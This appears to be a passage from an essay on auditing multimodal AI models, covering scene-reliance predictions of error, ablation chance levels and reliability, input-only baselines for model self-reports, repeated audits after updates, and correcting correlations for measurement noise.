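Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5 percent and a reliance of 40 points, while B has an ordinary error of 10 percent and a reliance of 10 points. If the scene misleads on 10 percent of questions, the predicted errors are 9 percent for A and 11 percent for B. If it misleads on 80 percent, they are 37 and 18 percent. Which model is better therefore depends on how often the scene misleads where the user plans to deploy it.

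Mohammad and Younis fixed their main predictions before the models answered the test questions, so they could not adjust the method to fit the results. On new images from two datasets, where 80 percent of the questions were misleading, the model with the lowest predicted error got 18.8 percent of questions wrong, compared with 30.4 percent for the model with the lowest ordinary error. Contrary to their prediction, the method gave no clear benefit on COCO, a third set of photographs. Nearly all the models answered its misleading questions correctly, so the predicted errors were several times too high.

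The failure on COCO shows that reliance measured on edited images can exaggerate the danger in ordinary ones. An auditor of the pesto assistant could similarly predict how many mistakes it would make in a month when many product pages were out of date, then compare the prediction with the actual number.

### Measured chance levels and repeated ablations

A score means little unless the auditor knows what it would be by chance. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studies models that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Attribution maps highlight the parts of the video that supposedly influenced the estimate. Researchers often judge these maps by how much of the highlighted area falls inside an expert's outline of the ventricle.

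The chance level for overlap is usually the share of the picture that the ventricle's outline covers. Han and Kim instead scored random maps with the same procedure as the real ones, and got a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. VideoMAE's real maps overlapped with the adult outlines 3.55 times as much as chance, and R(2+1)D's overlapped 4.20 times as much. This suggests that both models rely on the ventricle to a similar degree.

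Ablation showed a much larger difference. Han and Kim filled the ventricle with pixels taken from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, and did the same to a control region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle changed R(2+1)D's estimate six times as much as replacing the control region, but changed VideoMAE's only twice as much. In 62 percent of VideoMAE's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the highlighted area outside it had a clear effect.

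The result also depended on how many frames Han and Kim changed. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of each video's 32 frames. Replacing the ventricle in just those two frames had no more effect on VideoMAE than replacing the control region. The ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames, so this is the same problem as deleting one of several copies of a document.

Because the replacement pixels were random, Han and Kim measured each case in two independent batches, A and B, of three replacements each. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences between cases, as

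reliability = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two batches vary together, and Var is the variance of their average. The reliability was 0.90 to 0.98, so random noise explains little of the difference between the models. But high reliability doesn't mean the ablation is well designed. A test that changed only two frames could be just as repeatable and still miss the model's reliance on the ventricle.

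The auditor should also run the whole procedure, including any fitting, to measure the effect expected by chance. Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the models' internal states that tracked which option the expert had supposedly picked. In one model, altering this pattern affected the explanation more than a random alteration did. But a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of it came from the procedure rather than the information it was meant to isolate.

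### Baselines that see only the input

A model's report may match an ablation because it is easy to guess which source mattered. To test this, the auditor can give a separate predictor the question and the sources, but no access to the model's behaviour, and have it guess the source. If the model's report matches the ablation on 80 percent of questions and the predictor's guess matches on 78 percent, the report adds little.

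Several of the earlier results would look less impressive next to such a baseline. In the driving task, for example, always naming the set with the front camera should match most of the annotations. The weights in Modality-Adaptive Decoding need the same test, because a person can usually tell from a question such as "What kind of instrument is being played?" that it requires audio.

Ablation measures also need to be compared with simple baselines. In Mohammad and Younis's study, reliance on the scene had a correlation of 0.59 with how often 30 models reported absent objects in one set of difficult photos, while the models' general tendency to answer "yes" had a correlation of 0.70. Reliance was the better predictor on two other tests.

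The predictor should be as capable as possible, since a weak one makes the report look more informative than it is. It should also be tested on questions whose ablation results it has not seen, because it could otherwise memorise them.

### Repeating the audit

The auditor should run the intact input at least twice, because outputs can vary even when nothing about the system has changed. Always choosing the most likely next word removes deliberate randomness, but Javadov and colleagues note that the software they used to run open-weight models still doesn't reproduce its outputs exactly. The auditor should subtract this background rate of change from the ablation results, or at least report it next to them.

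The auditor also has to repeat the audit after an update, because a model's reliance can change while its accuracy stays the same. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, trained a model on eight tasks in sequence, involving images, documents and charts. After each stage, they suppressed one type of evidence at a time and measured the increase in the model's error on earlier tasks. Many stages lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points but greatly changed the relative importance of the types of evidence.

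Training the model to keep its old outputs reduced the average loss of accuracy from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. But on 66 percent of the test slices, accuracy then stayed stable while reliance changed substantially, compared with 14 percent under ordinary training. Part of this increase may be automatic, because a slice can count as a hidden change only if its accuracy is stable, and more slices met that condition. The measure also uses shares of reliance, so it doesn't show whether overall reliance changed.

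Chen and colleagues propose penalising changes in reliance during training. This would help only if the earlier model relied on the right evidence, because the penalty would also preserve a bad shortcut. A developer would need to compare the earlier model with an engineering analysis before using that model as the standard.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random noise in either measure makes agreement look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they don't affect the covariance between the measures. But they do increase the variance of each measure, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. It follows that

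observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the stated weights have a reliability of 0.6 and the ablation scores have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be only √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65, even if the true correlation is 1. An auditor who expected a value near 1 would wrongly conclude that the stated weights misrepresent the model's reliance on its inputs.

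Dividing the observed correlation by 0.65 gives an estimate of the true correlation, so an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.54. The margin of error is also divided by 0.65, so a margin of 0.10 on either side becomes about 0.15. It would be wider if we included the uncertainty in the reliabilities. The auditor should report both the observed and corrected values.

It is better to reduce the noise than to correct for it afterwards. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k independent repeats has reliability

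kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four repeats would raise the two reliabilities from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.86 and 0.90. The highest correlation the auditor could expect would then be 0.88 instead of 0.65.

The correction barely changes a correlation close to zero unless the measures are extremely unreliable. In Li and colleagues' study, the average correlation of 0.06 between stated and ablation rankings would rise only to 0.09 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. But some of the ablation scores were so close together that the reliability of those rankings may have been near zero. Dividing by such a small number would make the corrected value meaningless, and only repeated ablations could show whether the models' reports were wrong.

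The formula also fails if the two measures share errors. For example, a misleading prompt might push both the model's report and its answers towards the photo. This would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would inflate it further. To reduce this risk, the auditor can use different prompts for the reports and the ablations, as long as the prompts describe the same task.
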